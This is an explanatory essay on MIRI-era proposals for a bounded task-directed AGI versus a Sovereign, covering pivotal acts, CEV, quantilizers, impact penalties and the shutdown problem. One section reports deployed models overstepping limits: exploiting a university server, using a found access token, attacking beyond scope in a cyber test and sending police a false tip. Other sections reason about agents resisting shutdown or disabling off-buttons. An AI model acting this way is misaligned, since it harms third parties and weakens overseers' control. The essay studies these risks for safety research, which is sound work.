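# Task-directed AGI versus a Sovereign: objections to a bounded first AGI

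## What task-directed AGI is and why it was judged easier than a Sovereign

A task-directed AGI, or Task AGI, is a proposed artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) that carries out limited orders from humans and does not pursue long-term goals of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described it between 2015 and 2017 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and recommended it as the first AGI to build. The alternative was a Sovereign, an AGI that autonomously pursues long-term goals in the world. Yudkowsky thought a Sovereign with the right goals might be best eventually, but doubted that anyone could get one right on the first try.

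The terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted advanced AI systems into four types in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue objectives that may lie far in the future. A tool is software that computes things for a person to use and has no goals. According to the Alignment Forum entry on the term, "sovereign" means only that the AI governs itself, not that it rules anyone else. People who deliberately build a sovereign have to trust it above themselves in any conflict and give up every off-switch except those the AI chooses to keep.

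The four types do not cover every case. An AI that acts on its own preferences might have a preference for following human direction, which would make it partly a sovereign and partly a genie.

### Tool AI

In 2012 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, aimed at "Friendly AI", by which it meant a Sovereign with good values. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why he would not recommend donating to it. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built an AGI to maximize a "Friendly" goal, even after a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument for its safety.

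Karnofsky preferred an AGI that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to take it. He described an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions that both start by calculating which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool shows the user what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well. Because the tool has no instruction to maximize anything in the world, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from it. His tool needed no box because it had no goals, unlike an oracle, which people then usually discussed as a boxed agent with goals of its own.

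Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the design sounded safe only because Karnofsky had described its crucial parts in English. Such a tool needs a way to work out what the user wants, a model of the world, a method of finding good plans without checking them all, which no computer could do, and a way to explain the plan it chooses. Explaining a plan is harder than it looks. If the system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, humans cannot verify that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers might then require plans that users understand, but the program would then be searching for outputs that have a certain effect on a human mind. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that he will soon die of it, with 99.999% reliability. The patient then kills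 himself, which meets his request because it gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky did not rule out the design, but he argued that making it safe would take nearly the same skills and insights as making an agent safe. His own later proposal includes the human check on the AI's plans that Karnofsky wanted, but Yudkowsky did not share Karnofsky's hope that this check would make most safety research unnecessary. Karnofsky had also expected AGI to be a tool by default, because practically all software was. That expectation now looks wrong, since developers routinely run leading language models as agents.

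### The Task AGI

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a Task AGI as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. An order can be completed with bounded effort and resources, and further effort adds no value to the result. The operators (the people who give the orders) would set a short-term objective, and the AI would describe its plan and the consequences it expects. The operators would check these, let the AI act, and look at the results before giving another order. Humans do the long-range forecasting. Oracles are one subtype of Task AGI. Another is the "behaviorist genie", which knows a great deal about the material world but models human minds barely or not at all.

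Yudkowsky expected a Task AGI to have four advantages over a Sovereign. It can ask its operators questions before and during a task, if it recognizes that a situation is ambiguous. Its builders can limit its powers to what the task needs, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. Its tasks are limited in space and time. Its goal is also narrower. Adequately describing "cure cancer", with no dead patients or other side effects, is hard, but perhaps less hard than describing everything of value. Together, these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", in Arbital's words.

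In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI says that developers should work as hard as they can on safety and also keep the system's capabilities to a minimum, because each extra capability is one more thing to align with what people intend and one more thing that can fail. The design should still fail safely if the system turns out much smarter than planned. Bensinger was correcting some readers who had taken the advice to limit the AI's powers as permission to cut corners.

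The drawback of a Task AGI is moral hazard. Its operators may be tempted to misuse it for as long as they use it, while a Sovereign's makers face that temptation mainly during development.

MIRI left little public record of its switch from a Sovereign to a limited AGI. Commenters on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), by Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of the Friendly AI plan, placed the switch somewhere between 2014 and 2016. A reader of Bensinger's clarifications complained that MIRI had never explained why it went from a one-step plan to a two-step one. The Arbital articles come closest to an explanation.

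### Pivotal acts

An AGI that safely painted cars and did nothing more would leave the world as exposed as before to the next AGI project. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the first Task AGI to perform a pivotal act. The definition on LessWrong describes this as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Since about 2021, researchers have used the term for good events that "upset the current gameboard" by securing a win or making one much more likely.

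One example starts with a behaviorist genie that can build molecular nanotechnology. Its operators order a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible, and the genie finds a way to build it without simulating whole brains as tests. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives each researcher about 27 years of working time per calendar day. The researchers could work much faster than everyone else and check their work. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, so uploading them would not save the world by itself.

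The definition of a pivotal act is deliberately narrow because nearly any useful activity could conceivably affect the distant future. A researcher who wants a manageable topic, such as robotic cars and unemployment, can argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. If such arguments counted, people could raise money by talking about extinction and spend it on work that academia would have done anyway. An analogy on LessWrong illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards dealt until an ace turns up, where a red ace means a good superintelligence and a black ace a bad one. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Whether a limited AI could perform any pivotal act is a separate dispute.

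Put together, the proposal rests on four premises:

1. A task is easier to specify than human values.
2. The AI will stop when it has finished the task.
3. A bounded AI can do something decisive before rivals act.
4. The operators will give good orders.

The case for a Task AGI over a Sovereign depends on the premise that tasks are easier to specify than values. If that were false, there would be much less reason to accept the moral hazard of a Task AGI, since a working Sovereign would need no trustworthy operators once it was running.

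### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's intended goal for a Sovereign was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would do what existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it did and consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates extrapolation with a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator when there is only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, guessing that the friend would have asked for it had they known. "Coherent" means that the AI would act only on matters where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, it would prevent people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would presumably object, but it would not interfere with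 their choice of pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky considered a CEV agent far too hard to build as a first AGI. Its mission is open-ended, so it has none of the safeguards that come with a task. The goal also involves recursion. Even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are complicated and loaded with values, and engineers probably could not write down what they mean. They might first have to build an AI that learns what people mean by their instructions and then instruct it to carry out CEV, and every layer would have to work the first time. If AGI was twenty years away or less, Yudkowsky thought it wiser to plan for a Task AGI with a fairly simple pivotal act. Rival parties could then agree in advance to carry out CEV second.

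A 2023 correction to the same article illustrates the difficulty. The article had used Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views bargain, to show how CEV could protect minorities. In the correction, Yudkowsky accepted a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had pointed out. If the bargaining fails, the original model makes a randomly chosen delegate dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, the random draw is worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or slightly less than zero, so they would do better to hand over the entire future in exchange for not being tortured. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could miss this, potentially himself included, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

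### Pink cars and strawberries

Tasks are difficult too, even if they are easier than CEV. The running example in Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI should not paint everything else just to be sure of covering anything that might count as a car. It should not paint cars white and light them pink because white paint is cheaper. It should not run people over or use poisonous paint, and an abort button has to stop both the AI and any machines it has built. The hope is that nobody has to list all the ways of doing harm. What counts as a bad impact depends on most of what people value, but "big impact" may be a simpler notion, and an AI that avoided big impacts, or asked about them first, would avoid the big bad ones too.

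A commenter on Arbital reported a small case of the problem in a real robot. Researchers showed the robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognize success, and then trained it to produce what it recognized. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The engineers could see what had gone wrong and try again, and they fixed the fault by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints.

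In MIRI's standard test case for a bounded task, the AI has to place on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, though not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Nate Soares of MIRI explained the purpose of each clause in *A central AI alignment problem*. Copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond present technology, so the AI must be very capable. If it copies the strawberry rather than doing something else, this shows that its makers can direct it. If it then does nothing else, this indicates either that it is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, or that it has an excellent grasp of what humans mean by inaction.

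One objection to the test of making two strawberries and then doing nothing else is that even a well-aligned AI would fail it. Around 1.8 people die every second, and other projects may be close to building dangerous AI, so an AI that cared about human life would not make the strawberries and then stand by. The test may therefore be harder than the problem people actually have to solve, or a different problem. The goal is also odd, because it is hard to imagine raising a human being who values duplicating one strawberry and practically nothing else.

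The objection is right about an AI that shares human values, but MIRI did not propose to build one of those first. The strawberry task tests control. An AI that passes it will do nothing about a catastrophe if its orders end with that task, and this is how a Task AGI is supposed to behave. The objection does establish that "aligned" has two meanings here, and that success at one may not be a step towards the other. Soares also sets a low bar for safety, and is content to call an AGI "safe" if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, does not use such a minimal definition, because it is about a fuller solution rather than safe access to one capability.

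### Predicting people or limiting side effects

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted from the start that a genie offers much advantage over a Sovereign. In comments under the Arbital article, he asked readers to take any genie that is safe with humans involved and modify it to consult a human only occasionally. The rest of the time, it would predict what the human would have said and act on that prediction. Christiano argued that this version could fail catastrophically only if the original genie would have failed or a prediction was wrong. He thought wrong predictions should mostly be harmless, because predicting that a person will not order their own death takes no subtle grasp of human values. He also doubted that a genie could follow an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call harm, in which case giving it a bounded task would make the problem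 little easier.

Yudkowsky replied that some parts of what humans want are much easier to learn than others. A cautious genie can make a burrito with few side effects, and report the large effects it expects, without knowing what people would think about the long-run influence of AI burrito-making on society. He also distrusted approval as a target, because a powerful search for proposals that a human would approve may find a lethal one that the human approves by mistake. In his view, Christiano had shown only that the modified genie is as safe as the original, which left the whole problem of the original's safety unsolved.

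Yudkowsky was not very confident that a Sovereign is a lot harder to build, and put the probability at more than 50%. He also allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify. Going from a Task AGI to a Sovereign would then add perhaps 1%, and building only the Task AGI would avoid little of the difficulty. Soares leans toward this second view when he writes that aiming an AGI at all looks harder than deciding where to aim it.

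Language models have since made it easier to believe that an AI can learn human concepts. According to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, AI systems will plausibly have concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early enough for training to make use of them. Natural selection could not make humans care about genetic fitness this way, because humans had no concept of it until recently. The essay grants that an AI can know a concept without being motivated by it, and Soares regards correct answers to moral questions as weak evidence either way. In any case, understanding human concepts helps with both designs, since a system that understands "harm" is easier to direct to a limited task and probably also easier to align with human values.

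### The 2022 exchange

The fullest argument over whether CEV might be the easier target took place in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). Bensinger had written that humanity should use a limited Task AGI to get out of immediate danger and leave CEV for later. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, disagreed. She argued that an agent's utility function, the scale on which it ranks outcomes, is a natural concept that she expected to have a fairly short mathematical description. In her view, "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is not natural in this sense, because what counts as "undesirable" is very complex. She therefore thought extrapolated volition "might well turn out easier".

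Yudkowsky answered that if humans had a utility function and anyone knew what it was, nobody would need CEV. Developers can gather data on human preferences only while their AI is weak enough to be safe, which limits the data to a narrow range of situations. They would then have to rely on those data for a far more intelligent system that faces options no human has considered. No measurement could correct that system, since it could fool the human raters or disassemble them. He judged that training in CEV under these conditions would be "much, much, much more difficult" than training in corrigibility.

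These two arguments address partly different questions, since Kosoy was discussing how short the definition of the target is and Yudkowsky was discussing whether training can hit it. She answered him with a proposal called PreDCA, which tries to avoid the kind of training he described. The AI would work out which programs the physical universe was already running before anyone switched the AI on, pick out those that behave like agents, and infer their utility functions. Taking the humans apart later would not change the result, because the AI looks only at the past. Kosoy admitted that "running" and "agentic" are hard to define, and claimed a first approximation at best. The shortness of her definition therefore depended on unfinished mathematics, and on humans being close enough to agents with utility functions.

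John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that nobody can define limited impact or corrigibility without a lot of information about values, such as which changes to the world people care about and whom the system should take correction from. Christiano had earlier raised a similar doubt. Bensinger suggested limiting what the AI thinks about, for instance to one five-cubic-foot volume of space, so that nobody would have to define "impact". Wentworth replied that a system building nanotechnology in a small cube, while ignoring everything outside it, could give off waste heat on the scale of a nuclear weapon. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening in an AI as smart as physics allows, but he had in mind one only slightly beyond human ability, perhaps in Antarctica and monitored for toxic waste and similar hazards. He also said he knew of no line of research that would let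 anyone control an AI's attention in this way.

By then Bensinger had conceded that a Task AGI is "not necessarily strictly easier" than CEV, but he still favored it because he doubted that anyone could get CEV running in time. Once people know how to build AGI, he expected the first developers to have a few months or years before someone else destroyed the world with it. He also thought that a rushed CEV would fail worse, because a strawberry machine that is 95% right carries far less risk of causing suffering on an enormous scale than a Sovereign that is 95% right about what people want. Kosoy imagined a Sovereign that grasps that people do not want to die and preserves them forever in sensory deprivation, though she found this unlikely. Bensinger agreed that the chance was small but still found it terrifying. Wentworth added that much depends on what "95%" means, because an estimate of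 human values that is off by 5% everywhere would do reasonably well, but one that is wildly wrong in 5% of situations would not.

The argument from time holds only if the theory of CEV is unfinished when AGI arrives. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, hoped to complete the theory beforehand and spread it widely, so that whoever built the first AGI would know what to do with it. He expected AI systems to help with the work. Bensinger said he could imagine endorsing such a plan if AGI were more than 200 years away, but he thought timelines like 8 or 25 years were more likely. He also believed that getting CEV right would take decades of experience with working AGIs.

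## Whether a goal can be bounded so that the AI stops

An AI given a small task may not stop when the task is done. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) explained why with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop.

### The cauldron

Suppose Mickey programs the broom to look for actions with a high expected score, where the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Extra water adds nothing to the score once the cauldron is full, but the broom can never be quite certain that it is. The cauldron might leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, so a broom that puts this probability at 99.9% can still gain up to 0.001 by doing more. Nothing in its program gives it a reason to save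 effort, so it fetches another pail. In general, if every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes a little more energy, a maximizer will use all the energy it can get.

Mickey could deduct 0.0001 points from the broom's score for each pail. The broom would then stop once another pail added less than that to the probability of success. But the penalty covers only what Mickey remembered to include, so the broom can still flood the workshop with a hose. Soares also warned that a system with a bounded overall goal may contain subprocesses with open-ended goals, such as a component that keeps trying to improve the system's use of memory.

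### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any option above a set threshold instead of seeking the best one. Arbital's *Mild optimization* considers an AI that is allowed to carry out any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, where painting one car pink scores 1. This AI can paint the car and stop, but it is also allowed to carry out a plan that uses up the galaxy and has a 0.99999999 probability of success, because that plan's expected score is also above 0.95.

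The threshold rule also lets the AI replace itself with a maximizer, or build one. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this point in the LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. The title is too strong for this rule, which makes a maximizer acceptable but not preferable. The AI's choice among acceptable plans depends on how it searches, and building a maximizer could be an easy plan to find. Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AGI to do the work.

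Yudkowsky wanted mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal only as hard as needed, without building or becoming something that pursues it harder. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists this among eight open research problems and describes it as pursuing goals "without trying too hard".

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, the first author of that agenda, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions. The trusted distribution might be the plans that a competent person would come up with. Call the probability of an action a under this distribution B(a). The agent ranks all actions by expected score and keeps the top ones until their probabilities under B add up to q. It then draws one of these, in proportion to B. The probability that a quantilizer chooses action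 a is therefore

Q(a) = B(a) / q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

(If an action falls on the boundary, the agent counts only part of its probability.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under B. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, measured on any scale that starts at zero. The expected harm from the quantilizer is

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a) / q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ B(a) c(a),

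so it is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted distribution. With q = 0.01, the agent draws from the best 1% of plans. If one plan in a million from the trusted distribution causes a catastrophe, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 choices. It reaches this limit only if every catastrophic plan is in the top 1%.

The quantilizer result is the most solid in the area because the designers do not have to say what counts as harm. Quantilizers also partly avoid the satisficer's fault. If people rarely respond to a request for a pink car by building a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

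However, the bound depends on how safe the trusted distribution is, and it applies to each choice separately. Over a thousand independent choices, a risk of one in 10,000 adds up to nearly 10%. Quantilizers also perform poorly when good plans are rare. Suppose that only one plan in a billion from the trusted distribution would achieve a pivotal act. With q = 0.01, the agent would choose it at most once in ten million tries. Its designers could set q to one in a billion, but the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe would then be far above 1, so it would guarantee nothing. This is a problem for a Task AGI because people would want one mainly for plans they could not have found themselves.

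### Low impact

Mild optimization limits how hard the AI tries, and low impact means completing a task with few side effects. An AI needs both, because if it tried as hard as possible to have a low impact, it would search for strange ways to reduce the twentieth decimal place of its impact score, and would probably find any flaw in how its designers defined impact.

Arbital's *Low impact* defines impact as a distance from what would follow if the AI did nothing. Designers fix a policy of inaction, π₀, and penalize any other policy π in proportion to the expected distance between the outcomes of π and π₀. An order to cure cancer shows what can go wrong:

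- **Offsetting.** A cure lowers the death rate. The AI could bring its impact back down by killing as many people as it saved.
- **Stasis.** The AI might edit its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to hold everything else in its expected state.
- **Chaos.** Any action changes the weather eventually. If the air molecules will end up somewhere else anyway, the penalty gives the AI no reason to avoid causing a hurricane on purpose.

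Designers might exempt everything that follows from the cure. That would let patients notice that they are well, but it would also let a cure made of self-replicating machines consume the biosphere. Distinguishing these cases seems to require judging which consequences are good, and low impact was meant to avoid having to specify that. The choice of distance measure raises a similar difficulty. An AI's actions might shift the planets' orbits slightly over a billion years, and if distance means mass moved, killing everyone on Earth is trivial in comparison.

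The most detailed early proposal came from Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They gave the AI the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u is the score for the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty matters. The task score has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so the AI cannot justify a huge impact with a huge gain. The penalty has no upper limit. For the comparison, the AI's power-on signal passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The AI then compares the world in which the signal arrived with the world in which it did not.

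One of their measures describes the world by billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. The AI estimates R itself, so nobody has to measure all the facts. They hope that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of them. Because the measure compares probabilities, it also solves part of the problem of chaos. If an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a close election, the measure counts the AI's impact as low, since nobody could have predicted the result. Another measure asks how much information a very good reasoner would need, decades later, to tell whether anyone had switched the AI on.

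Designers could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and reduce it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that the designers might take a million safe steps and then jump straight past useful behavior to dangerous behavior. They also acknowledged that there might be no safe setting, because news that an AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy and the future of AI. Another problem they raised is that the AI calculates its own penalty, and an error in how the designers defined that calculation might let it change the result by modifying itself.

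A pivotal act has an enormous impact by definition, so a working impact penalty would seem to forbid it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a possible way around this. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI, Alice, supplies the horizontal coordinate, and another, Bob, supplies the vertical. Alice is designed to consider only what happens if Bob is off, in which case the laser misses and her answer changes almost nothing. Bob likewise considers only what happens if Alice is off. Both give correct coordinates, and the laser hits. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is on, and it requires a task that people can divide into two parts, each harmless on its own.

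### Two penalties and the dispute over baselines

Later researchers wrote penalties that a learning agent in a small simulated world could use. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the main ones. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed, penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is the highest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a number slightly below 1. A state that the agent can never reach gets 0. For a current state s and a baseline state b, the penalty is the average over all states y of

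max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

If breaking a vase cuts the agent off from half of all states, and each had a reachability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.4.

Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could do at goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

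Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

for goals with positive values. Suppose an agent that does nothing could score 10 on one goal and 5 on another, and an action would change these to 12 and 2. The penalty is (2 + 3) / 15, or one third. Relative reachability ignores gains in ability, but this penalty counts them, which discourages the agent from gathering power.

Researchers disagree about what to compare the agent's actions with. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to reverse its own past effects, even after people have come to rely on them. A third baseline, what would happen if the agent stopped acting now, removes both incentives. But a self-driving car that stops acting in the middle of a bend will crash,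 so this baseline makes the crash the "low-impact" outcome. Some reversals are also desirable, such as a robot closing a door that it opened to fetch groceries.

The attainable utility penalty has another loophole. An agent that must not increase its own abilities can build a second agent that it does not control, and the penalty will not count what the second agent can do.

Turner and colleagues later tested their method in SafeLife, a set of large game worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where an agent can easily wreck patterns unrelated to its task. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects when the method preserved its ability to pursue just one randomly generated goal. This was encouraging because nobody had told the agent which patterns mattered, but no agent in such a game can look for loopholes as a superhuman planner could. Naiff and Goel still described their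 formal definitions as illustrations and first steps, unsuited to real-world problems.

An imperfect measure might still be useful for deciding what to ask the operators. Arbital suggests that the AI could list all the large effects it expects from a plan, in order of size, and let the operators approve or reject them. They could allow a cancer cure to raise the world's population and still forbid other large effects. The measure would have to catch every large effect, but it would not have to separate good effects from bad ones.

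### The shutdown problem

If the AI goes too far anyway, its operators will want to switch it off. A corrigible AI would let them, but a maximizer has a reason to resist, because a switched-off broom cannot make sure the cauldron is full. Mickey might add a suspend button that changes the broom's goal from filling the cauldron to being suspended. The broom could then suspend itself but leave a second broom to keep filling the cauldron. Even if suspension were defined perfectly, the broom would have a reason to press the button itself or stop anyone from pressing it, depending on which goal was easier to achieve.

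Soares gave three conditions for a good solution. An operator must be able to switch between the two goals, the system must have no incentive to control which goal is active, and it must have an incentive to keep its normal work from accidentally disabling the button.

An obvious approach is to make the AI indifferent to the button. Suppose a plan has an expected score of v if nobody presses the button, and p is the probability that somebody does. The designers compensate the AI so that it also expects v if the button is pressed. The plan's total value is then

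(1 − p) × v + p × v = v.

The probability p has dropped out, so the AI ranks its plans as it would if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button. It has no reason to tamper with the button, so it meets the second condition. But it fails the third, because it will approve a software update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build subagents that ignore the button. In 2017 Soares knew of no method that met all three conditions.

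The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proposed giving the AI incomplete preferences. It would prefer some outcomes to others when it runs for the same length of time in both, but would have no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two careers will choose whichever offers slightly more money, but someone who cannot compare them may stay undecided even if one salary rises slightly. In the same way, Thornley's AI would not give up even a little to delay its shutdown. He and his colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds, reducing their reward when they repeatedly chose runs of the same length. The agents learned to work effectively within each length and to choose between lengths roughly at random. But such an AI will also give up nothing to keep the shutdown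 button working, so meeting Soares's third condition requires something more.

An abort button has to stop any machines the AI has built, as well as the AI itself. Arbital therefore calls a plan "abortable" if the AI can quickly convert it into a low-impact plan at any time. This definition depends on a good measure of impact.

### Overreach by deployed models

Christiano thought that machine learning could handle most of these problems, because people would reject plans with huge side effects and the AI would learn to avoid such plans. Developers have since trained language models in roughly this way, without writing down a utility function or an impact penalty, but the models sometimes overreach on limited tasks.

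Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models. According to Park's (2026) Korean-language summary, most of them involve what Anthropic calls "persistence", or working around a restriction instead of stopping when the model cannot finish the task as given. When a public tool that Claude Mythos Preview needed for a scientific analysis did not work, the model extracted code from the university server hosting it and exploited a flaw to run its calculation there. Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on URL length.

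Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gave no rates, so readers can't tell from its report how common this behavior is. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organizations. That rate comes from a hacking exercise, so we can probably infer little from it about ordinary use.

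These cases support part of the cauldron argument. Giving the models a narrow task did not keep them to narrow means, and they treated restrictions as obstacles to finishing. But Soares's broom keeps going after it has almost certainly succeeded, to gain a little more certainty, while these models kept trying at tasks they had not completed. None of Anthropic's four categories involves a model that finished its task and then gathered resources to make sure it had succeeded.

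The models also did things that an ideal maximizer would not do. Anthropic found that in an earlier set of cybersecurity incidents, the models had never departed from the exercises they were given and had sometimes tried to stop. One case in the October report involves no obstacle. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages, and it sent a police department a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions banned purchases and logins, among other things, but "did not rule out form submissions", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report. The model was filling a gap in its instructions, and there was no score for the tip to raise.

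Training offers a simpler explanation than ideal maximization. If flawed training rewards a model for exploiting a loophole, which researchers call reward hacking, the model may learn to use workarounds elsewhere. Better training could in principle remove this habit, whereas the cauldron argument applies to any maximizer, however it came about. But the habit may be hard to remove. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of the October cases, but users give models ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and on classifiers that monitor what the models do.

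## Whether a bounded AI can be powerful and competitive enough

A Task AGI that reliably stops is of little use if it is too weak for a pivotal act or if less careful developers overtake it. Yudkowsky came to doubt that any AI could be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to end the danger. By 2022, he thought neither a CEV Sovereign nor a limited, corrigible AGI would work with the methods then available, although he still considered the limited AGI less hopeless.

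### The argument against "pivotal weak acts"

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of text conversations about how hard alignment is. In the first, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could do enough good before it became dangerous. Richard Ngo is an AI safety researcher, and Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah took part in later conversations. Yudkowsky's argument has four steps:

1. A pivotal act needs a plan that succeeds in the real world.
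2. Finding such a plan takes strong consequentialist planning, which means searching for actions by predicting their results and choosing those that best reach a goal.
3. Strong planning is dangerous whatever task it serves.
4. An AI too weak to be dangerous is therefore too weak to perform a pivotal act.

Like Bensinger, Yudkowsky expected the first developers to have only a short lead, between three months and two years at best, in which to stop others from destroying the world with AGI. His example of an adequate act was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip AI runs on. He did not recommend this and used it only to show how much power an adequate act would take. He argued that if people could do something adequate without AGI, they could start today.

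Soares illustrated the third step, which is the least obvious, with a plan for founding a company that would succeed almost every time anyone followed it. Such a plan can overcome opposition, no matter who or what wrote it, because it must include ways to deal with competitors and recover from setbacks. An operator who tries to switch off an AI is also a setback to the AI's plan, so the designers want a plan that overcomes nearly every other disturbance but does not resist this kind.

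Yudkowsky made the same point with an imaginary time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but if killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, it will output actions that kill them. He thinks that the danger comes from the strength of the search, and that calling the machine a tool or a scientist does not reduce that danger.

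In 2022 he concluded that "There are no pivotal weak acts." He thought each use of AI that people proposed as safe either required powerful and dangerous thinking after all or left some other laboratory free to destroy the world six months later. He also argued that humans could not check a pivotal plan before the AI carried it out, because the plan would depend on facts about the world that they did not know. This argument undermines his earlier proposal, in which the operators' review of each plan is a main safeguard.

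Yudkowsky claimed that developers will not get a safe and powerful AI by default, though he did not claim that one is impossible. He compared the problem to building an AI that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. When Ngo's questions led him to consider an AI that is superhuman at designing nanotechnology but not at understanding people, he answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". That AI is close to the behaviorist genie he had suggested on Arbital.

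A pivotal act may not require such strong planning. An act may be beyond people today simply because it takes too much work, without requiring superhuman insight. Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers would be no cleverer than the originals but would work much faster, and cheap AI workers of roughly human ability might have a similar advantage. But Yudkowsky told Ngo that he could think of nothing an AI barely smarter than a human could do to end the danger, except build a Friendly AI, and he thought no one could trust an AI with that unless it was already fully aligned.

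### Ngo's replies

Ngo pointed out that AIs very far from general intelligence had already met several "grand challenges", including chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding. He expected this to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research. He argued that evolution had shaped humans to survive and compete for power but hardly to do science, so an AI trained mainly on science might become a brilliant scientist long before it was any good at taking over the world. His candidate for a pivotal act was a breakthrough in alignment research by such an AI.

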